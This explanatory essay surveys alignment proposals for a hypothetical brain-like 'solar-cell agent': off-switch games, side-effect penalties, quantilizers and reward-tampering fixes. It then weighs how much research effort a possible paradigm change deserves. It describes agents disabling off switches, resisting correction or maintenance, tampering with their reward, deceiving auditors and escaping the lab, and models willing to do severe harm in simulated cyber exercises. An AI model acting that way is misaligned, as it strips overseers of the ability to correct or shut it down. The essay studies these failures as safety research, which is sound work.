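Between about 2015 and 2020, alignment researchers mostly worked with small agents in grid worlds and video games. They expected advanced AI to be a reinforcement learner that made plans to reach a goal, something like the solar-cell agent. They asked how such an agent could learn what people want, how to limit the damage if it learned the wrong thing, and how to keep it from tampering with its own reward. Interest in these questions faded once companies could get decent behaviour by adjusting a model that had already learned from human writing. The questions would become urgent again if someone built a brain-like agent.

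### Learning what people want by watching them

An *inverse reinforcement learning* system watches a person and infers which reward function would explain their behavior, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner is given a reward function and works out how to behave. If a technician keeps remaking cells that work but have uneven edges, the system infers that she cares about evenness, even if she has never mentioned it.

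A robot that adopted a person's reward function unchanged would sometimes make mistakes. After watching her drink coffee, for example, it might conclude that it should drink coffee too. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed *cooperative* inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share one reward function but only the person knows what it is. The robot does best by helping her get what she wants, so it has reason to watch her, ask questions and treat her corrections as evidence of what that is.

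*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to shutdown. In the game, a robot can bypass the human by acting at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and being off is worth 0. If the robot leaves its off switch alone and waits, and she always decides correctly, she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, 4 more than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with this goal never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it gains whenever it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

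A real person will sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. If she errs a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. Waiting is still the robot's better option if she errs 10% of the time, but it has no advantage at 40%. The paper's example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

### When a confident agent stops deferring

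The robot's confidence matters as much as her mistakes. If it becomes 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so an error rate of 1% removes the advantage of waiting. With these payoffs, the robot waits only while her error rate is lower than the probability it assigns to the action being bad.

This leads to an objection called the problem of fully updated deference, which is that an agent has no further reason to defer to people once it has learned everything it can from them. In its first year, the solar-cell agent might be 60% sure that the manager would want a certain experiment, and ask her. By the third year it might be 99% sure and know that she misjudges 3% of proposals. Going ahead then has an expected value of 9.8, compared with 9.6 for asking, so the agent goes ahead, even if it has to disable the off switch to do so.

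If the agent's confidence is justified, this is what the manager would want. But the agent would make the same calculation if it had misunderstood her. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Ryan Carey's finding that an agent with wrong starting assumptions about people's values or rationality can resist correction even within the framework meant to prevent such resistance.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another weakness. In their game, the robot learns what the human wants only from her decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide alone. The solar-cell agent would have years of emails, meetings and laboratory notes to learn from. Its designers couldn't solve this by making it permanently uncertain, because an agent that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows with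 the number of options it has.

Later work made the game more general. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allowed for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gave each side information that the other lacks. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes the result as showing that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. For example, the solar-cell agent might know that a gas alarm is false because it has just tested the sensor. The staff would switch the agent off and ruin a month's work, so even an agent that shared their goals exactly could have a reason to stop them.

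### A revival in Minecraft

Assistance games remained a minor subject for years. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), this was because planning while uncertain about the goal seemed to need far too much computing, and because the robot needs an accurate model of how people behave. Earlier experiments had mostly used around ten possible goals or fewer.

In one experiment, a person builds a house in a world like Minecraft, and an assistant helps without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the person wants. They both gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each wrong block. The assistant extends AlphaZero, a program that plans by searching ahead, with a neural network that predicts rewards and the person's next actions.

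An assistant trained by standard reinforcement learning without such planning barely helped. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Working with a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158. It also helped real players, who rated it nearly as highly as an expert human assistant. In one case it built the walls too tall, and after the player broke a single block, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

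AssistanceZero plans with learned predictions, so it is closer to the solar-cell agent than a chatbot is. But every possible goal was a grid of blocks, and the researchers could compute the true reward during training because they had chosen which house to build. A laboratory has no list of everything its manager might want and cannot score thousands of practice runs against her true wishes.

The designers must also tell the agent how a person's behaviour relates to her wishes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can't learn this relation from its own data, because it never observes the true reward. Researchers usually assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones. That assumption fails if the agent has manipulated the person it is learning from.

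A brain-like agent poses a more basic problem. In an assistance game, the robot is assumed to want what the person wants. But watching the manager, like reading written principles, would update the agent's world model with what she wants without making the agent want it too.

### Deference without doubt

Some recent proposals would have the agent defer to people regardless of how much it still has to learn. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the off-switch game to an assistant that talks, and proves that a small set of separate aims can keep it corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off. The aims are strictly ranked, so no amount of success at the task makes up for disabling the switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance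 game in which the robot can also cause its own shutdown. A good design should give it no reason to cause its shutdown or to disable the switch.

Byrnes's toy formula for desire, *w · x*, can't express a strict priority because it is a weighted sum, so enough solar cells would eventually outweigh the off switch. His *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a variation that could. Learned circuits like the Thought Assessors feed into a short, readable function that combines their outputs into a single score. Programmers could write the priority into that function and change it at any time. But the circuits would still learn their assessments from experience, so one trained to predict whether the off switch will work might fail to detect a new way of making it useless, such as persuading the night staff never to press it.

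### Limiting side effects

Another group of proposals accepts that the designers will get the reward wrong and tries to keep the damage reversible. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation. The agent has its main goal and also a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue. It estimates how well it could achieve each of them, and loses reward for any action that changes those estimates much:

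penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The scale is usually the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over all the auxiliary goals, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the solar-cell agent has three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing, and λ is 2. Ordering solvent would earn 1 point and use up a little money, which lowers one of the values to 9.7. The adjusted reward is 1 − 2 × 0.3/30 = 0.98. Taking control of the supplier would earn 1.3 points but change the values to 14, 13 and 8. Its adjusted reward is 1.3 − 2 × 9/30 = 0.7, so the agent orders the solvent instead.

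The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, and one of the paper's five grid worlds shows why. The agent has to reach a goal square, but the game switches it off after two steps unless it disables an off switch. An ordinary agent disabled the switch, and so did an agent that lost reward only for reducing its abilities, because staying on doesn't reduce them. The agent with the full penalty left the switch alone, because staying on would have made it much more able to achieve almost any goal, and the penalty counts that gain.

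The auxiliary goals in these experiments were random. Five were enough to stop the agent in one grid world from pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes with the ability to achieve many others, so designers can protect the goal they should have specified without knowing what it is.

A simpler agent without a world model failed the off-switch test. If an auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on, and later points are discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. The successful agent used a model to compare disabling the switch with doing nothing until it was shut off, which makes the penalty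 far larger. The solar-cell agent has a world model for such comparisons, although Turner's planners had perfect ones.

### A penalty for language-model agents

Attainable utility preservation was hard to use outside small worlds. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three limitations. The agent has to compute the best possible result for every auxiliary goal, designers have no principled way to choose λ, and the method doesn't guarantee a limit on how often the agent will do harm.

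Their version replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, such as smaller language models, that score each proposed action. The penalty measures how far those scores differ from their scores for a safe default. After each action, the system adjusts its own caution:

new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η scales the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, one harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so the system needs 19 harmless actions to return to its earlier level of caution. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm stays near or below the target, even in hostile conditions. In their tests, weaker overseers restrained a stronger coding agent that was trying to do harm, and the method reduced unethical behaviour in text-based games.

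The guarantee holds only if someone notices the harm. If the solar-cell agent falsifies a record and nobody finds out, the system records the action as harmless and becomes less cautious. A long-run average also gives little assurance about an act that only has to happen once, such as sending a copy of the agent out of the building.

Both versions also need a safe default, and doing nothing isn't always safe for an agent running a furnace. The choice of comparison can also lead to bad behavior. Some agents in Turner's experiments compared the world with how it would have been if they had never acted. They rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back so that it broke, as it would have without them.

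An agent that never stops learning raises a further problem, because each successful experiment increases what it can do in future, and the penalty measures that increase. A penalty high enough to prevent a takeover of the supplier might also discourage the discoveries that the laboratory wants. Designers could exempt abilities that come from research, but the exemption may also cover learning how to deceive the auditors, since that is a kind of research too.

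### Choosing at random from good options

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how hard an agent optimizes. It starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a conscientious technician might take, ranks them by how well they serve its goal, and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares the trusted distribution to a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is probably fine, but an agent that searched for the most extreme apple might choose only among bad ones.

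The method is appealing because it puts a simple limit on the risk of disaster. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formal definition in which each action above the cut-off gets its original probability divided by *q*. If technicians cause a disaster in one decision out of a million, and the agent chooses from the best 1% of what they might do (*q* = 0.01), it causes a disaster in at most one decision out of 10,000. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which actions are disastrous.

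At 50 decisions a day, the agent would make about 55,000 decisions in three years, and that limit would allow five or six disasters. The limit is weaker for a disaster that takes several unusual steps. If the agent chooses from the best 1% of actions at each of three steps, a particular sequence could become up to a million times more likely than if the technicians were choosing. The agent could avoid this by choosing whole plans at once, but then the technicians must be able to think of the whole plan.

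Quantilizers also lose performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimization because they restrict all of an agent's planning, including the useful parts. It favours limiting how far ahead training rewards the agent, as in MONA. Quantilizers' safety benefit also depends on the original distribution, because the proofs about power-seeking in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* cover them too. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studied quantilizing agents as a defence against faulty reward signals, but left open how an agent might set its own cut-off.

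### Where would the trusted distribution come from?

*Embedded Agency* raises this question about quantilizers in general, and a brain-like agent's own actions don't provide a good answer. The agent starts out acting randomly, when even the best 1% of its actions would be useless, and by the time it is competent, it has learned its actions from the reward function that the quantilizer is meant to guard against.

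A pretrained language model could fill the gap. Developers who pick the best of 100 answers from such a model are doing something close to quantilizing, since this makes no answer more than 100 times as likely as it was under the model alone. The language model could propose 1,000 experiments, the solar-cell agent's value function could rank them, and the laboratory could run one of the top ten at random. This seems sensible for the first year, when most of the useful experiments would resemble published ones.

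By the third year, the language model would have to propose steps in processes that no text describes. It could read the agent's notes, but if each suggestion has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being the best next step, 1,000 suggestions almost certainly won't include it. The laboratory would then have to do without the discovery or let the agent add its own proposals, which would not come from a trusted source.

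Not every language model is trustworthy enough either, because the limit on disasters is useful only if the model's original rate of disasters is very low in the situation at hand. Choosing the best 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions would have provided no protection in Anthropic's simulated cybersecurity exercise, where the model was usually willing to do severe harm. A model with little or no reinforcement learning might be a safer source of proposals, although they would probably be worse.

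### Judging plans by the current reward

The remaining proposals concern agents that interfere with their own reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish changing the reward function from feeding it false information about the world. In 2019 they wrote that existing agents mostly could not do much of either, which helps explain why the problem seemed remote.

Their remedy for the first kind goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. An ordinary reinforcement learner prefers the future in which its reward function, whatever that has become by then, gives the highest total. The alternative is to score imagined futures with the reward function the agent has now:

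ordinary agent: total of R(sₜ; θₜ)

current-reward agent: total of R(sₜ; θ_now)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at a future time *t*, and θ stands for the settings of the reward function. The second agent gains nothing by rewriting those settings, because the old settings determine the score.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function pays for rocks by mistake. The agent can walk to the user, who corrects the function, or step on squares that change the settings directly. Different designs lead to different behaviour:

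| How the agent chooses | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes future reward, whatever the settings | Makes both objects pay, then collects both |
| Uses its current reward and expects its goals to change | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward and plans as if its goals will never change | Doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds |
| Tries to learn which reward the user intended | Visits the user first, then collects diamonds |

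Judging plans by the current reward stops the agent from cheating, but it can also make the agent protect a mistake in that reward, depending on how the agent thinks about its own future.

### Why brains roughly do this

Byrnes thinks human brains already judge plans by something like their current goals. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he describes a brain-like reinforcement learner as an agent with desires, plus a learning algorithm, pictured as a little "demon", that keeps editing those desires to match the rewards received. The agent can't query the reward function about imagined events, so it has to plan with its current desires.

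If the solar-cell agent considers editing its reward function so that every cell counts as a thousand records, its world model correctly predicts an enormous reward. But the value function scores the idea by what the agent currently wants, and the edit wouldn't produce better cells, so the idea scores close to zero. Similarly, Byrnes has never taken cocaine and finds the idea of taking it mostly neutral, even though he knows it would give him intense feelings.

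The protection is incomplete. Credit assignment links a reward to whatever the agent is thinking about when it arrives, and sometimes that will be the reward signal itself. Byrnes expects this to produce a mild liking for reward, as most people have, rather than an obsession. Usually, the agent learns to want the things that bring reward before it learns about the reward signal. A child learns that candy is good, and by the time she hears about signals in her brain, she already expects the reward from candy, so there is no surprise left to credit to anything else.

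One successful experiment could undo all this. If the agent edits the function out of curiosity and receives 1,000 points when it expected none, then with a learning rate of 0.1 the value it assigns to editing rises by 100 in a single step, far above the value of any other option.

Unlike Everitt's agents, brains and the solar-cell agent plan with a learned value function that the reward function keeps changing, and this difference matters for correction. Byrnes notes that he wouldn't mind if his brain gradually came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would very much mind if it made him stop loving his children. He expects an agent that understands its own demon to sabotage the demon by default, like the agent that avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

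Designers would prefer an agent that plans as if its goals will never change. A planner like MuZero's seems to do this automatically, because it uses its present value function to choose every move in the futures it imagines. But the solar-cell agent's world model would also include the agent. After three years of maintenance visits, the agent would predict that a certain kind of visit leaves it less interested in solar cells. It could then plan to avoid such visits, even though nothing in its code refers to future changes to its goals.

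*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tries to construct goals that lead an agent to accept updates. It gives the agent the reward the agent would expect if no update took place. Accepting an update would then not reduce the solar-cell agent's reward, so the agent would have no reason to avoid the maintenance visit.

Everitt and colleagues examined a different use of prediction, in which the agent follows the reward function it would have had if it had behaved in some safe, fixed way. The solar-cell agent would then gain nothing by pressing the staff to change its reward, because it would still follow the one they would have chosen without the pressure. However, the agent has to predict the staff's choices in a hypothetical history, and its predictions become less reliable as three years of discoveries take the laboratory further from that history.

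### When the world model changes

A different remedy is needed when the agent can feed the reward function false information about the world. In a second version of the grid world, the agent can tape small pictures of diamonds over its camera. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing reward on what the agent believes is there instead of on what the camera shows. The solar-cell agent would then gain no reward from the brighter lamp, because it knows the lamp makes the cells look better than they are.

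This resembles using a probe to reward an agent for its thoughts. Everitt and colleagues identified a complication that continual learning makes worse. Suppose one version of a world model represents 90% confidence in success as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number would then reward the opposite of what its designers intended.

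An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to keep its world model unchanged. This motive would be at odds with the purpose of a machine built to make discoveries, and it might make the agent reluctant to adopt better theories. An agent that ignored future changes wouldn't have this motive, but the staff would still have to update the reward function every time the agent's concepts changed.

Byrnes suggests making the agent want correction by applying the kind of edit in his plan for mediocre alignment to the agent's concept of the demon continuing to edit its desires undisturbed. The agent would then have a reason to protect its own training, but it would do so just as firmly if the reward function contained a mistake, so the staff would still have to notice the mistake themselves.

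## How much research to devote to a possible change of paradigm

Alignment researchers once prepared for machines like the solar-cell agent and got language models instead. If brain-like AGI came next, they would again have spent years studying a different kind of machine. The field therefore has to decide how much effort to devote to brain-like AGI, which may never exist.

In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes gives what he calls a diplomatic and an undiplomatic reason for working on the safety of brain-like AGI. The diplomatic reason is that nobody knows what algorithm AGI will use, so different people should prepare for different possibilities, and very few are preparing for brain-like AGI. The undiplomatic reason is his forecast that language models will fall short of AGI, but someone who rejects that forecast can still accept the argument for hedging. Byrnes wants future developers to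 find something useful in the literature when they have to write a reward function and don't know what to put there.

### People and money

*Foom & Doom 1* estimates that probably more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. This is Byrnes's impression, not a survey result. He supports it by naming large employers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he once scrolled through 20 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, before he found one that didn't depend on this assumption. He says many of these people would agree that AI methods might change, but they answer every other question as if they won't.

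Researchers' beliefs about how likely a change of paradigm is don't show how they ought to divide the work. If every researcher gave the change a 20% chance and worked on whatever she considered most likely, nobody would prepare for it, although everyone took it seriously.

Little safety research has been done on brain-like AGI. Jed McCaleb and the Astera Institute have funded Byrnes since August 2022. Adam Marblestone, who wrote the sympathetic essay in Asterisk, proposes a larger programme to compare the innate reward circuits of related species with different social instincts. He thinks it would need some very large brain-mapping projects, new research groups and more than a few years.

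Companies are raising billions of dollars to build alternatives to language models. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in April, at a $5 billion valuation, to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they want agents that learn continuously from their own experience instead of from people. Byrnes had already responded to a book chapter by Silver and Sutton with an essay arguing that their approach has an unsolved alignment problem.

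Other companies concentrate on world models. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs has $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Odyssey, a smaller company, raised $310 million (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*). AMI Labs, Odyssey and Ineffable together have about $2.4 billion. A program that simulates scenes could supply one part of a brain-like agent, but it is not such an agent itself because it has no desires.

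### A simple model

Suppose the field spends a share *x* of its effort on the new paradigm and the rest on language models, and *p* is the chance that the first AGI belongs to the new paradigm. Suppose also that research on one kind of system is useless for the other, and that returns are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of effort adds the same amount of progress. Apart from a constant, the expected progress on whichever system arrives is

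p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x)

If the new paradigm has probability *p* and receives a share *x* of the effort, moving a little more effort to it gains *p/x* per unit and loses *(1 − p)/(1 − x)*. The gain and loss are equal when *x = p*, so a 20% chance justifies 20% of the effort. The table shows what the field would lose by devoting only 5% to the new paradigm, as a share of its total effort.

| Chance of a change | Best share | Loss from spending only 5% |
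|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | None |
| 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 20% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 56% |

If a change of paradigm has a 20% chance, devoting 5% of alignment research to it is as bad as dividing the work perfectly but losing 13% of all alignment researchers. One more person on the new paradigm would add nearly five times as much as one more on language models, since the ratio of probability to research share is 0.2/0.05 = 4 for the new paradigm and 0.8/0.95 = 0.84 for language models.

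Using a logarithm favours hedging. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula exaggerates the harm of doing no research by treating it as infinite. The formula also assumes that progress is equally valuable in both cases. If progress on brain-like AGI were worth three times as much, perhaps because that kind of AGI is more dangerous, a 20% chance would justify 43% of the effort.

### Work that helps with both

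Some research on language models would also help with a brain-like agent. If each unit of it does a fraction *s* as much good there as specialized research would, the best share for specialized research falls to

(p − s)/(1 − s)

If *p* is 20%, the share is 11% when *s* is 10% and zero when *s* is 20%. Someone who gives a change of paradigm a one-in-five chance could therefore reasonably devote no research specifically to it, if a fifth of the value of ordinary alignment research carries over.

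That result depends on one kind of research being able to replace the other. The average is misleading if an essential piece is missing. A thousand papers on how to word a constitution might produce a respectable average, but the laboratory still wouldn't know what to write in the solar-cell agent's reward function.

### Waiting for a warning

Researchers could also carry on as they are and switch when a new paradigm begins to work. Suppose they have ten years before they learn which kind of AGI is coming, followed by a warning period in which everybody works on that kind. With a 20% chance of a change, the best share of research to devote to the new paradigm during the first ten years is 20% if there is no warning, 14% with one year of warning, and 8% with two.

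Byrnes expects zero to two years to pass between the time when brain-like AGI seems irrelevant and the arrival of superintelligence. He thinks the work in between might take 30 person-years or less, because a new paradigm will attract little attention until it can do something that language models can't, and by then its developers will have solved most of the hard problems. He also guesses that training a human-level system would need only about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides. He says the new paradigm will "probably" arrive 5 to 25 years after June 2025, but adds that nobody knows.

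One commenter argues that the change would be much slower. Developers would first have an inefficient version of the new algorithm, which might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human lifetime of learning to match top experts. That version would therefore run in large data centres, and it would be automating much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The same commenter estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computing to get from the level of a skilled human Go player to far above the best one. Another commenter, who spent years in a laboratory that modelled the cortex, hopes that brain-like systems will learn badly for a while before they learn well, giving people time to take the danger seriously.

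The slower account seems more likely, because developers rarely find the efficient version of a method first. But even two years of warning would leave too little time for work that can't be hurried, such as mapping the brain and training people. Training is slow because someone has to understand the problem before they can teach it to the rest of the field. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarizes similar advice from the research organization RAND, which wants the United States to spend money now to keep its policy options on superintelligence open.

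### Reasons not to hedge

If language models reach AGI first, all the specialized research will be wasted, and the people who did it could instead have worked on aligning the systems that are already breaking into other companies' computers. The model includes this risk in *p*, but people who hedge can easily forget it.

Even if a new paradigm follows, language models may do the alignment research for it. Suppose the field gets only one year of warning, but language models multiply its output by ten during that year. The field would then do the equivalent of ten years of work at today's pace. If the chance of a new paradigm is 20%, the best share of research to devote to it before the warning falls to zero, which is a strong argument for leaving the problem until later.

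Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI good enough to do alignment research could invent superintelligence more easily, so its help would come too late. He welcomes help from language models but expects them to remain tools, like a search engine or a programming library. He also points out that people are often impressed by wrong ideas about alignment. Mathematicians can check a proof by computer, but researchers can't test a proposed reward function for the solar-cell agent until someone builds the agent. Ten times as many plausible proposals might therefore lead to much less than ten times as much progress.

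Research on a system that hasn't been built may also be aimed at the wrong design. Marblestone concedes that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain is steered might not help with an artificial superintelligence. If there is a 50% chance that the specialized research would be misdirected, a 20% chance of a paradigm change justifies devoting only 11% of the effort to it. Inefficiency matters less. If researchers make only a tenth as much progress per hour because they have nothing to experiment on, the best share stays at 20% under logarithmic returns, because the slowdown reduces the benefit by the same amount however many people work on the problem.

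The last danger is that safety researchers might help somebody build brain-like AGI. Byrnes thinks progress towards the new paradigm depends on people who experiment with small models and publish the results. He considers inventing it part of the problem, even if its inventors say it will be safe. One of his critics concedes that he may be withholding his best arguments that the change will be fast because publishing them would be hazardous.

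The risk of publishing safety research depends on its subject. A developer would learn little about how the cortex learns from a paper on which rewards make an agent honest, but might learn a great deal from a detailed map of the cortex. Companies with billions of dollars will look for the cortex's learning algorithm anyway, so any one safety paper matters less, but publishing the algorithm could still do harm.

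### The evidence of 2026

In June 2025, Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to show that people can fail to find a simple idea for a long time. Nobody had proved the hypothesis, despite a million-dollar prize. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described it as no closer to a solution than before, but a proof produced with AI settled it in November.

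It was one of several successes. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. In July, AI resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials (Fortune, 2026). In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) still called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", but that judgement was hard to defend three months later.

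These results are strong evidence against the idea that language models were about to level off. In December 2025 Byrnes joked that they would do so "any day now". In February 2026 he said that "plateau" had never been the right word, because he expects language models to keep improving at many things and to lack only certain abilities, such as building a new field of knowledge over many years without people. This claim is more careful but harder to test, since almost any result that a model produces in a single project is consistent with it.

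The results also don't refute it. The AI systems started from centuries of human mathematics. Byrnes contrasts this with the growth of number theory from nothing, in which each generation built on concepts the last had invented. He would also want to see an AI start a company and grow its revenue to a billion dollars a year without human help. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is remarkable evidence of reasoning ability, but fairly weak evidence about whether an AI could do either of these things.

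His comparison of language models to search engines has held up less well. A system that can prove what mathematicians couldn't prove in a century and a half might also work out how the cortex learns. Progress in language models makes them more likely to reach AGI themselves, but it could therefore also make a change of paradigm come sooner. Someone who thought at the start of 2026 that a change had a 50% chance should probably lower that figure now, though not to zero, and should expect less time to prepare if it does happen.

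### When the paradigms merge

Developers might never have to choose between language models and brain-like algorithms. Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that major gains in ability were coming from using more computing power for reinforcement learning, which would make language models gradually more like the solar-cell agent. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists paradigm shifts as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself. Developers could follow several of these at once. The commenter who expects a slow change also thinks people would combine an early brain-like algorithm with a language model, or give it more human examples to imitate than a brain uses, because this would make it useful sooner.

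On this view, *p* is no longer the chance of a single event. Research on language models that keep learning from reward would be useful this year and might become more useful later, which would raise *s* and reduce the need for a separate programme. But *s* would rise only for research on how reward affects a model. Research on wording system prompts would not become more relevant to the solar-cell agent, even if other parts of the language model came to resemble that agent.

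This forecast seems the most plausible of the three. It is a reason to move researchers towards reinforcement learning in language models first, and to keep a smaller group on agents trained without imitation.

### What would survive a change

Work that helps with both language models and brain-like AGI can be scored for each as a fraction of what work specialized for that system would achieve. If the field already divides its specialized work in the best way, the shared work is the better choice when the two fractions add up to more than 1, whatever the chance of a paradigm change.

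Containment and testing would probably carry over best, because sealed test environments and instruments that an AI can't alter depend on what the AI can reach and hardly at all on how it learned. Developers of language models already need them, as the break-ins during cybersecurity exercises showed. Byrnes also wants test procedures to be ready before brain-like AGI looks important. A more capable agent would find more ways out, so researchers would have to keep improving these methods, but they wouldn't have to start again.

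Research on how rewards shape goals comes next. It covers reward hacking, the effect of imperfect judges, and methods such as MONA. This kind of research has already carried over from one paradigm to another, since researchers used human comparisons to train game-playing agents before they used them to train chatbots.

Debate and similar oversight methods rank in the middle because their rules would carry over but the results with fixed language models might not. Interpretability ranks slightly lower because only its methods would transfer. Researchers could use them to build new probes, but a catalogue of the concepts inside one language model would be of little use for another kind of network.

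Constitutions, character training and the choice of pretraining text would carry over least well because they rely most on imitation, though a written standard could still guide the new agent's judges.

Research on human social drives is a hedge against a change of paradigm. It may be worth almost nothing if language models are enough to reach AGI, but if they aren't, it could supply the reward function that Byrnes's imagined developers are looking for. So few people do this research that a handful more would make a large difference. They could start with the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes expects to find the social drives, without studying the cortex's learning algorithm.
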